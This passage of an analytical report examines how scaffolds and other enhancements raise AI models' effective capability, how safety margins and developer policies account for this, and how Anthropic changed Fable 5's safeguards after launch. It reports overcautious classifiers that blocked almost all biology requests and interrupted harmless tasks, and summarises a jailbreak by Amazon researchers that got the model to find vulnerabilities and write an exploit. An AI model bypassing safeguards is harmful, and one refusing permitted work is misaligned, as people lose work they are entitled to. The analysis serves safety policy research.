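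Most results were less dramatic. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific work, the specialist scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the benchmark of office-style tasks that Starace used, the scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Any two models had only about a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both scaffolds.

Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether the scaffold or the model explained more of the differences in accuracy. They used regression, a statistical method for working out how closely one quantity follows others. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which together accounted for about 52% of the variation. They then added the identity of the model and the identity of the scaffold separately, and the scaffold improved the prediction more.

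That seems to contradict the results above, since *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and Liu and Han found that the model mattered more than the scaffold. Part of the reason may be that stronger models tend to be more expensive, so the regression's cost term accounts for some of the difference between models. The leaderboard's scaffolds also differed more in quality. Its general scaffold was sometimes a poor fit for the task, whereas the three that Liu and Han compared all worked well on programming.

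Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results depend on using that particular scaffold as the baseline. The alternatives would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. Most of the specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark and may be overfitted to it, meaning that they work less well on others. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the researchers' guidance.

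They also say they have too little data from different dates to show whether scaffolds have improved or how much more they could improve. Their hundredfold saving, like the gaps in the experiments, is a difference between two scaffolds rather than a gain over time.

### Other reasons a score can rise

Anyone can study the tasks in a public benchmark and adjust a scaffold until its score goes up. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by designing SWE-agent on a separate set of practice tasks, but not every team explains how it designed its scaffold. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested agents on newly collected tasks, and the best combination of agent and model solved 19.25%, compared with 43.20% on SWE-bench Verified. The new tasks may be harder, but agents also did better on new tasks from the projects that SWE-bench uses (22.96%) than on those from other projects (18.89%), even though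 the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. Either the scaffolds suited the familiar projects, or the models remembered them from training.

SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, so a model may well have seen the finished repairs in training. Yang and colleagues checked for this and found no relation between a problem's age and SWE-agent's success rate. Any memorization would distort comparisons between models more than a series of scores for one model. If the weights don't change, the model has the same problems memorized in 2024 as in 2026, so memorization alone can't explain a rise in scores, though a better scaffold might help the model use what it has memorized.

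*SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined the repairs that GPT-4 had made with SWE-agent on the full benchmark. For about a third of them, the problem report already contained the solution. Others passed the tests despite being wrong or incomplete. Removing all these doubtful repairs lowered the score from 12.47% to 5.49%. *UTBoost* (2025) applied stricter tests to the Lite results and found a much smaller effect, with SWE-agent using GPT-4 Turbo falling from 18.00% to 17.33%. If doubtful repairs were equally common under every scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo's gain would shrink in proportion but not disappear.

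Leaderboards also depend on which results people choose to submit. Companies made 74 of the 133 entries that Martinez and Franch found on the Verified leaderboard, and many of those companies sell programming tools. A company has little reason to submit a new scaffold that did worse than its old one. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, an earlier study by Martinez and Franch (2025), notes that the design of many entries is unclear because submission requires no detailed documentation.

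Selective submission makes working on a scaffold look more effective than it typically is. This matters less for estimating effective capability, which depends on the best method available, although the top score among many usually reflects some luck. Public scores can also understate effective capability, because a company may keep its best scaffold private.

### Old models in new papers

Academic papers are another public record of what models can do, and they are often out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. It defines the publication elicitation gap as the difference between the AI systems a paper tested and the systems a reader today would take it to be about. For example, a 2026 paper might test a small 2024 model without tools and conclude that AI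 can't diagnose patients. The gap is large because a reader would probably take this as a finding about current AI.

Gringras and Salahshoor could quantify one part of the gap, which is how far the tested model was behind the best one available at the time. They measured this on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. Across the 12,668 papers with enough information, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

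The size of the gap is uncertain because few papers report when their tests took place. For papers that don't, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that reported a date and had a score for the model, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

They could read the full text of 4,766 papers and found that most left out important settings. When the model had an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% of the papers said whether it was on. When the model could use tools, only 5.6% said whether it had access to any. These gaps would make it very hard to assemble a series like GPT-4 Turbo's from academic papers.

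The 10.45 points mainly reflect researchers testing older or cheaper models. Despite the similar name, this is not the elicitation gap of a single model, and a thief couldn't gain the points by writing a better scaffold. Gringras and Salahshoor do illustrate the effect of weak elicitation by reducing Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps. But only three steps use measured results from that benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model.

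### How much capability is still unused

Researchers disagree about whether released models have large abilities that nobody has yet drawn out. Those who think they do point out that people discovered most of what GPT-3 could do only after its release. They add that companies spend relatively little time exploring their current model because they are in a hurry to train the next one. Sceptics often ask for an example of something useful that current models could do with better elicitation. Those on the other side reply that nobody could have described today's methods three years ago either. If they are right, a model that passes a safety test today may already have the ability the test was meant to detect.

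The other side thinks the gap has stayed about the same or shrunk since GPT-4. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This builds in habits that a scaffold once had to supply, such as checking one's own work. METR did not find an advantage for Claude Code and Codex, and the margin between the best and the median entry for Claude 4 Sonnet was narrow, both of which fit this view. Sceptics add that when a model fails to fix a difficult bug in unfamiliar code, it often seems to lack the ability, and no prompt would provide it. When a long, careful prompt does work, its writer may have done part of the thinking.

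One way to test the two views is to compare an old model using the best later tools with a new model. On SWE-bench Verified, the best public result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 62.2%. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 58.2% with the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold, according to *Satori-SWE*. So good elicitation helped about as much as one new model. The old model soon fell behind, as EPAM's entry with Claude 4 Sonnet reached 76.8% in August 2025.

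Gundlach and colleagues think progress could soon slow if there is little room to improve on the best existing scaffolds, or if stronger models start to build their own tools. But they consider it more likely that scaffolds will stay as important as they are now or become more important.

Models probably have the least unused capability in programming, because companies earn a lot from it and a computer can check the results. Developers have put much less work into tasks such as running a small business or operating ordinary software through a screen. One rough upper bound on the possible gain assumes that, with enough effort, a model could do as well on these tasks as on the ones it was trained for. Critics answer that this bound leaves out methods nobody has thought of yet.

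There is even less public evidence about dangerous abilities, because few people publish their best methods for eliciting them. Even some who doubt that the gap is growing think a determined group could get considerably more help with biological weapons from existing models than tests suggest. The small gap on Cybench is consistent with either view, because it could mean there was little left to gain or that hardly anyone had tried.

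## Estimates of future gains and the safety margins built on them

Before a developer releases a model or decides how heavily to guard its weights, it needs to estimate what people will be able to do with the model later. Experiments and leaderboards can't measure this directly because they only cover existing methods. Developers usually estimate how much past enhancements improved capabilities, assume future ones will add a similar amount, and start taking precautions that much earlier.

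### Converting a gain into training computation

The main unit for these estimates is the compute-equivalent gain from the December 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues: the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match an enhancement. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 60% on a test when it has a web browser, and a model without a browser would need 10²⁶ operations to reach 60%. The gain is then

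*C′/C* = 10²⁶ / 10²⁵ = 10.

Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers, usually one per technique, and ran no experiments themselves. These papers rarely contain the exact comparison that the formula needs, so the researchers could often find only a lower limit on the gain. For example, OpenAI researchers had trained a verifier, a second model that rates 100 candidate answers to a maths problem and picks the best. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights and a verifier beat a version with 175 billion weights and no verifier. The larger version took about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain from the verifier must be more than 26.

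Where no such pair existed, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a score rises by the same number of points each time training computation grows by the same factor. In another maths experiment, a model trained with 200 times the computation scored 20 points higher. Training the verifier on human checks of every step, instead of on final answers alone, added 8 points. Under the assumption, this gain is equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

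This method is very sensitive to the assumed slope. LATS, a scaffold that explores many possible sequences of actions, scored 39 points higher than the plain ReAct loop on a question-answering test. Davidson and colleagues estimated from only two models that ten times the training computation adds 15 points. At that rate, the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training computation by 10^(39/15), or about 400. If ten times the computation added 25 points instead, the multiplier would be only about 36.

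### How large the gains were

Davidson and colleagues report at the top of an online summary that some enhancements improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would, at less than 1% of the cost. Further down, they give a typical range of 5 to 30 times. In the paper itself, most of the gains are above 5 times and many are above 20. The table shows an example of each of the five types of enhancement.

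| Type | Example | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | LATS | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times higher |
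| Choosing among solutions | A verifier with 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | Unchanged |

The paper also reports gains well above 20, but the largest are the least reliable. The gain for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, exceeds 3,900 when human judges rate the answers. However, OpenAI had trained the model to please human judges, and it showed no gain on many ordinary language tests. The method of assumed slopes gives a gain of 1,200,000 on one maths benchmark for scientific fine-tuning combined with a vote among many answers. Davidson and colleagues think some of these numbers are implausibly high. Overall, they judge that enhancements can be worth increasing training computation by a factor of 10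 to 100.

The claim about cost also needs qualification. Fine-tuning on scientific papers took about 10% of the original training computation, and a few other entries were above 1%. Some techniques require no one-time computation but use far more computation for every answer. Human labour is an additional cost. The verifier trained on individual steps required 800,000 human judgements, which would take over 1,100 hours even at five seconds each.

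Still, most of these sums are small next to the cost of building a model, so thieves who could not have afforded to train a model could afford to improve a stolen one. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4. One per cent of that is $500,000, and 0.01%, the share that was enough to teach GPT-3 to use a browser, is $5,000.

A stolen copy could also learn from a newer model through distillation. Researchers at Microsoft fine-tuned a small model, Orca, on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it then roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. In their survey, Davidson and colleagues put the gain at about 10. The technique needs a stronger teacher, so it couldn't improve a stolen copy of the best model until somebody released a better one.

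### Why a gain on one test says little about another

The model in the table that learned to use several tools gained a factor of more than 20 on some tests and 7 on answering questions. It gained nothing on translation, although one of its tools was a translator. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt gave a gain of a factor of about 2 on two tests and more than 26 on a third.

A large gain can also mean that training is a poor way to improve at the task. If ten times the computation barely raises a benchmark score, even a modest enhancement will look equivalent to an enormous amount of training. The measure doesn't work at all for tasks that require running code or browsing the web, because a bare language model can do neither, and no amount of training would let it match an agent. Davidson and colleagues therefore give few figures for scaffolds, the kind of enhancement that outsiders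 have worked on most since.

The underlying papers also have biases. People who invent a technique tend to test it where it does well. In some comparisons, the larger model was trained on too little data for its size, which made it weaker than its training computation would suggest and made the enhancement look stronger. When Davidson and colleagues used newer models to recalculate the gain from step-by-step reasoning, it was much smaller.

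The age of the list matters even more for estimating what is left to gain. Many of the techniques date from 2021 to 2023 and were tested on models with little post-training. Developers now train models to follow instructions, use tools and reason before answering, so much of this gain is already in the weights. The figures show how much people could add to those earlier models, but they are a much weaker guide to how much anyone could add to a model released in 2026.

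### Why the gains don't multiply

Davidson and colleagues doubt that combining enhancements yields anything close to the product of their separate gains, though they found few studies that measured enhancements both separately and together. If the gains did multiply, solved examples in the prompt (26 times), a verifier (26 times) and step-by-step reasoning (9 times) would make a model equivalent to one with more than 6,000 times the training computation.

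One reason is that different techniques often fix the same mistakes. For example, a verifier and a majority vote both help by picking a good answer from a large set, so adding a vote doesn't help when the verifier has already found the right answer.

The programming system AlphaCode shows how uneven the additions can be. DeepMind added six improvements one after another to a model with a billion weights, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of them lowered the score slightly when DeepMind added them. All six together were worth a factor of about 6, no more than many single techniques in the survey.

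Some combinations do work well. Adding a majority vote to the scientific fine-tuning raised the estimated gain from 5 to 12 (a factor of 2.4) on a test of science knowledge, but only from 5 to 6 (a factor of 1.2) on a test of school maths. Nobody has measured a ceiling on the total gain from combining enhancements, though Davidson and colleagues say it would help policymakers to know whether one exists.

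### A forecast made largely of guesses

Eli and Joel, researchers working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to turn these one-off estimates into a trend over time. They published the result on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They wanted a trend because, they argued, any assessment of what happens if a closed model is stolen or leaked should include the enhancements that people will add to it afterwards.

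The paper describes its estimates as very rough and warns that they involve a lot of guesswork, not all of it well justified. It mainly concludes that the existing data can't support a good forecast. The trend extends the survey by Davidson and colleagues, so it has every problem those figures have and also depends on an assumption about how fast new techniques will arrive.

Eli and Joel wanted experiments on how well enhancements combine and on performance in tests of dangerous abilities, which they would rather measure directly than infer from an average gain across many tasks. An average could be badly wrong for a thief who wants the model for one purpose. If enhancements multiplied a model's effective training by 10 on most tasks but by only 2 on designing a pathogen, a forecast based on the average would exaggerate the danger, and if the numbers were reversed, it would miss most of the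 danger.

### From an estimate to a margin

A developer can set a safety margin by dividing the amount of training computation at which it expects models to become dangerous by the gain it expects from later enhancements. Suppose it expects danger at 10²⁷ operations and expects enhancements to be equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation. It should then have its precautions ready at 10²⁶ operations, because enhancements alone could make a model of that size dangerous.

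The result depends heavily on *g*. A gain of 5 raises the alarm to 2 × 10²⁶, and a gain of 100 lowers it to 10²⁵, a twentyfold difference in computation. Both gains are defensible readings of the survey. A developer that assumes a gain of 100 will pay for strong security around harmless models, while one that assumes a gain of 5 may release or lose a model that later becomes dangerous. The danger point is also uncertain, and a margin for enhancements does not correct an error in estimating it.

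The margin only has to cover gains that the safety tests didn't include. If testers give the model a browser, a good scaffold and plenty of computation, much of the expected factor of 10 may already be in their scores. Thorough elicitation and a wide margin are therefore partial substitutes.

A developer can also build the margin into the test. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's early rules, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least 10% of attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A model that usually failed could still reach the threshold, which left some room for people to make it more reliable later.

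Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need a smaller margin if it watches how customers use the model and can block risky enhancements as they appear. A developer can't do this with a stolen copy. The margin for a hosted model has to last until the next round of tests, when the developer can tighten its safeguards, but the margin for a model that might be stolen has to last as long as the copy could remain useful.

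The difference could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that enhancements multiply a model's effective training by 3 every year. A developer that tests a hosted model every six months would need a safety margin of about 1.7 times (the square root of 3), but covering a copy that stays in use for three years would require a margin of 27 times (3 cubed).

### METR's example protocol

METR (2024) worked out in more detail how a developer might apply such a margin. Its example protocol covers AI agents that could do serious harm with little human help. One route to that harm is theft, in which someone steals the weights and then prompts or fine-tunes the model to carry out a harmful plan. METR also says that even keeping the weights needs its own safety judgement, as do using the model, releasing it and training a bigger one.

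Under the protocol, testers first give the model tasks of widely varying length. They sort the tasks into levels, where level 0 contains tasks that take a person 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks that take 4 to 16 minutes, and so on, with a factor of 4 between levels. They work out the model's success rate at each level and add up the rates to get a total, *L*. The score in hours is

*H* = 4^*L* / 60.

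In one of METR's examples, a model always succeeds at level 0 and succeeds 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time at the next four levels. The rates add up to 3.34, which gives a score of about 1.7 hours. If a better scaffold raised the success rate by 25 percentage points at each of the two hardest of these levels, *L* would rise by half a point and the score would double to 3.4 hours.

The developer then adjusts the score for gains that might come later and compares the result with its danger thresholds. The size of the adjustment depends on the decision being made. If the decision is whether to publish the weights, the adjustment should allow for fine-tuning by outsiders. METR offered its 2024 scaffold experiments as evidence for how large the adjustment should be. In those experiments, the score rose from 30% to 38%, though the increase was uncertain.

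METR was not prepared to defend a full set of thresholds. It offered only the conservative rule that a model with a time horizon below one hour is unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer later trains a version with four times the computation. The rule is of little use for the best current models, because leading models could already complete hacking tasks of about 14 hours in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, though those tests measure time horizons differently.

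The protocol also sensibly ties the model's computation budget to human labor costs, setting it at no less than twice what it would cost to pay a person for the same task. Cost calculations should assume standard efficiency savings unless these would be impractical even for a stolen and modified copy. Because the budget is set in money, it buys more computation as prices fall, but a test can only use prices at the time.

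METR judges elicitation by whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the result, and it suggests giving a team about a month to try. If the team finds no large improvements in that time, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will find them without a major effort. But the team may have missed an easy trick, and general progress with agents could later make a difficult improvement easy. A longer test would reduce the first problem but not the second, which matters more for a stolen copy that remains in use for years.

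### When later users are better than the testers

In a capability test, testers stand in for the people who might misuse a model. The test puts an upper bound on the risk only if the testers are at least as good at eliciting the tested ability as those people will be. A developer can often meet this condition for the present, since a few dozen skilled, well-funded staff will probably outdo a lone terrorist and can read the same published research.

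Over several years the comparison becomes much harder, because any of those lone terrorists could use whatever thousands of researchers and programmers invent and publish in that time. No company can hire a testing team that could match the whole field's future work.

To deal with this, the developer can forecast how much methods will improve and leave a margin, or it can repeat the tests regularly with the newest methods and strengthen its safeguards when the results get worse. Repeated testing is more reliable because the developer measures next year's scaffolds when they arrive instead of guessing how good they will be.

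Re-testing is less useful after a theft, however. If new tests show that last year's model has become dangerous, the developer can restrict its own service the same day, but not a stolen copy. Re-testing might still be worth doing, because the developer could warn the authorities or secure its other models sooner. But any protection against the stolen copy had to be in place before the theft, when the developer had only a forecast of the model's later capabilities.

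Comparisons between models can create a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry group of leading developers, describes a common shortcut that saves a great deal of testing. If a new model does worse on biology benchmarks than an older one that the company considered safe to release, the company can treat the new one as safe too. But if people have since learned to get more out of the older model, the original judgment may no longer hold, in which case the judgment about the new model rests on the same error. The Forum stresses proper elicitation and consistent testing for this type of comparison. It also notes that the timing of tests should depend on how easily a developer can reverse a release. A developer cannot reverse a theft.

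### How Anthropic's margin disappeared

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set a sixfold safety buffer in effective computation, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more training. Under it, the company would also re-test its models every three months to catch later enhancements.

A sixfold buffer is small compared with the gains in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, in which many single techniques gave gains of more than a factor of 20 on their best tests. It may have been reasonable for general ability, because gains on a favourable benchmark overstate the gain elsewhere. The buffer also had to cover new training. If a developer tests again only after a fourfold increase in effective computation, a factor of just 1.5 remains for everything else by the time of the next test.

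Anthropic (2026) still lists on its website the shortcomings it found in its October 2024 review of the first year. In one area of risk, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, because its methods couldn't give a confident figure. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. One round of testing was three days late. Anthropic judged that none of these shortcomings had posed more than minimal risk.

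The company then replaced the fixed numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a record of the changes, and the table compares three versions.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | 1% of computation | Enough to match what attackers would probably try | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |
| Margin | A factor of 6 | Informal estimates of future gains | No set figure |
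| Checks without a new model | Every three months | After six months of accumulated enhancements | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic said in 2024 that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. The wide variation in published estimates supports this view. But uncertainty about the right size is also a reason to keep a generous buffer, and outsiders can check much less of an informal estimate than of a number.

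At the start of December, the July 2026 version of the policy was still the newest that Anthropic listed. It requires Anthropic's regular reports to cover every model the company offers to the public, including old ones, and to set out the evidence about what each can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is one such report. This requirement should catch capability gains that come without a new model. However, the policy doesn't explicitly require Anthropic to repeat its earlier tests with newer scaffolds, which the 2024 rule about accumulated enhancements implied more clearly.

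The policy requires extra reports between the regular ones only when Anthropic has a significantly more capable or riskier model. If someone published a much better scaffold for an existing model, it would not require a new analysis until the next regular report, which could be up to six months away.

The duty also covers only models that Anthropic still offers to the public or uses internally on the date of the report. This makes sense for a hosted model, since nobody can misuse a service that has closed, but a stolen copy could still be running and improving.

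### Where theft comes into the rules

Anthropic's policy does cover theft, mainly as something to prevent. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor "theft of model weights" will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For the most dangerous abilities, it recommends security that could withstand ordinary operations by the world's leading hacking organisations. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation on known chemical and biological weapons, but says it can't commit to following all the recommendations on its own.

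A developer could satisfy that standard by making theft unlikely, without estimating what a stolen copy could do three years later. The policy includes no extra capability margin for that case.

Anthropic has also given a reason to worry less about theft. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard for models that could help with biological weapons need not stop sophisticated insiders. It was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought a universal jailbreak, which reliably gets past a hosted model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft. That may well be right if the thief keeps the copy private. But if the thief publishes it, anyone with enough computing power can run the model unguarded, and Anthropic can't patch the published copy as it could patch a jailbreak.

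Other companies have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025. Eleven cover the security of the weights. Seven, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, commit the developer to eliciting a model's full abilities during testing. Nine set out when tests should happen, usually including some after release.

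OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs the safeguards during development. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm if there were no protections. This definition is a useful starting point for thinking about theft, because a stolen copy has no external safeguards. But it describes the model's ability at the time of the test, so any allowance for later enhancements must be made separately.

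METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are still behind the leaders, addresses theft most explicitly. Under it, a company can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model fails relevant tasks despite the kind of effort that a malicious person with the full weights and code might make. That includes fine-tuning the model for harmful work, connecting it to the most useful tools and running several copies together. Once a company's models pass a certain level, it must repeat the process at least every six months to catch better enhancements. The template binds only companies that adopt it.

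### Europe and California

Company policies have since served as a foundation for both the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose AI a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to METR, companies that sign it must define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. The company can then check later gains against that fixed tier, including gains from a better scaffold. As published in July 2025, the same part of the Code also calls for a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the assessment and weak elicitation during it, but leaves the size of the margin to the company.

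Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and decide whether a model has reached them. The section on thresholds doesn't prescribe a re-testing interval or a safety margin. But developers must follow what they publish, so if a company promises in its framework to re-test its models every six months, the promise becomes a legal duty.

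Anthropic's commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company describes as voluntary and has revised four times since the rewrite of February 2026. Anthropic says it deals with the specific requirements of laws such as Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

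## How developers changed safeguards on models already in use

Company policies and laws describe when a developer should reassess a model. The fullest public record of what a developer has done in practice is for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic changed its safeguards three times in the two months after release. In two cases from 2025, a model gained new tools, once from attackers and once from its developer.

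These cases bear on the claim that developers tighten safeguards because a model's effective capability has risen. Testing that claim requires distinguishing a rise in capability from a bypass, or jailbreak, which gets the model to do something it could already do but that its safeguards normally prevent. If a better scaffold lets a model finish a cyberattack that it used to abandon halfway, its capability has risen. One way to tell the two apart is whether the technique would also help someone who faced no safeguards. A scaffold that keeps track of a long attack would help that person, but a way to disguise forbidden requests would not.

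### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. In April, it had given an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said then that a general release would have to wait until safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In the month before the June launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

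The new safeguards were mostly classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, programmers using the API instead got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback.

The safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes the many people who never ask about viruses or hacking. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, so a working biologist would have triggered the safeguards constantly.

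Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, partly because it worried about well-funded groups and partly because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, though Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. Gene therapies use this kind of virus, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

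Anthropic judged that the model fell just short of its threshold for helping to create new biological or chemical weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It relied mainly on the classifiers to reduce the remaining risk, although it acknowledged that a determined state could have a significant chance of bypassing them entirely, for instance by stealing the weights.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Another outside partner tried harmful cybersecurity requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. That test used single requests, but a patient attacker can make thousands.

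Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It wanted to use the data to study new jailbreaks and detect attacks spread over many requests.

All these measures were in place on the day of release. They were a response to a new, more capable model, so they don't show how a developer reacts when people find ways to increase the capabilities of a model already in use.

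### The hidden safeguards

Anthropic at first handled requests about developing leading AI models differently from the other subjects. If a request looked like work on training a rival to Claude, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer worse without telling the user. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced the original description. The methods included altering the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal signals as it ran, and adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

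Anthropic said it worried that Claude might speed up other developers who would then release powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Many users objected that paying customers could get bad answers without ever knowing why. On June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did with requests flagged for biology and hacking.

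Willison reproduced Anthropic's apology and its explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weak points. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it ship quickly with few false alarms. By that reasoning, the change let honest users know when they were getting a weaker model, but probably also caused more false alarms. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

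Anthropic changed the safeguard in response to complaints from users. Nothing in its explanation suggests that the model had become more capable in those two days or that anyone had found a way past the safeguard.

### The export-control order

Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on the afternoon of June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

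The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic objected the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

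Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos-class models.

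Anthropic explained the bypass by describing how it sets its classifiers. They block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band a "safety margin", which is unrelated to the margins for future capability gains. It allows a classifier to make a small mistake without letting anything dangerous through. Anthropic made the band much wider for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. In the company's view, the Amazon technique bypassed the classifiers only for requests within this band.

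The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence for that view. But it covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5, and an attacker might have taken the same technique further. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in a mild verdict while its best models were offline.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor but trained a new classifier against it, working closely with the government. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques. Anthropic also said government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

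The new limits had a drawback, which was that they caused more false alarms during ordinary programming and debugging. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) described them as a response to the government's concerns. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, addressing those concerns may have been the limits' main benefit, since an attacker could have got the same help from several other models.

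The episode also led Anthropic to start drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

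The first question makes a jailbreak's score depend on what the model can do. If a new scaffold made a model much better at hacking, an old jailbreak for that model would become more serious, even though nobody had improved the jailbreak. The score can also fall. Once other freely available models can do the same tasks, a jailbreak that unlocks those tasks matters less, and the developer has less reason to keep blocking them.

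### Looser safeguards from August to November

Anthropic's later changes to Fable mostly reduced blocking. On August 7 it released a new biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. To make it, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on examples based on the new rules.

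Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology could now reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their research.

Users had come to mock the old classifier. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one who complained that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Others had sessions stop in the middle of a task because of harmless requests.

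Anthropic had expected this frustration. It launched with a very broad classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Its biology safeguards were therefore strictest at launch, and Anthropic relaxed them as its classifiers improved. The second claim describes the opposite order, in which safeguards start looser and tighten as people learn to do more with the model.

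On September 1, Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1. According to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic now allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Less than three months earlier, the government had shut down Fable 5 over a report in which the model mainly looked for vulnerabilities.

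The 60% is relative to Fable 5's previous safeguards. If those included the July classifier, which had increased false alarms in programming, some of the improvement only reversed that increase.

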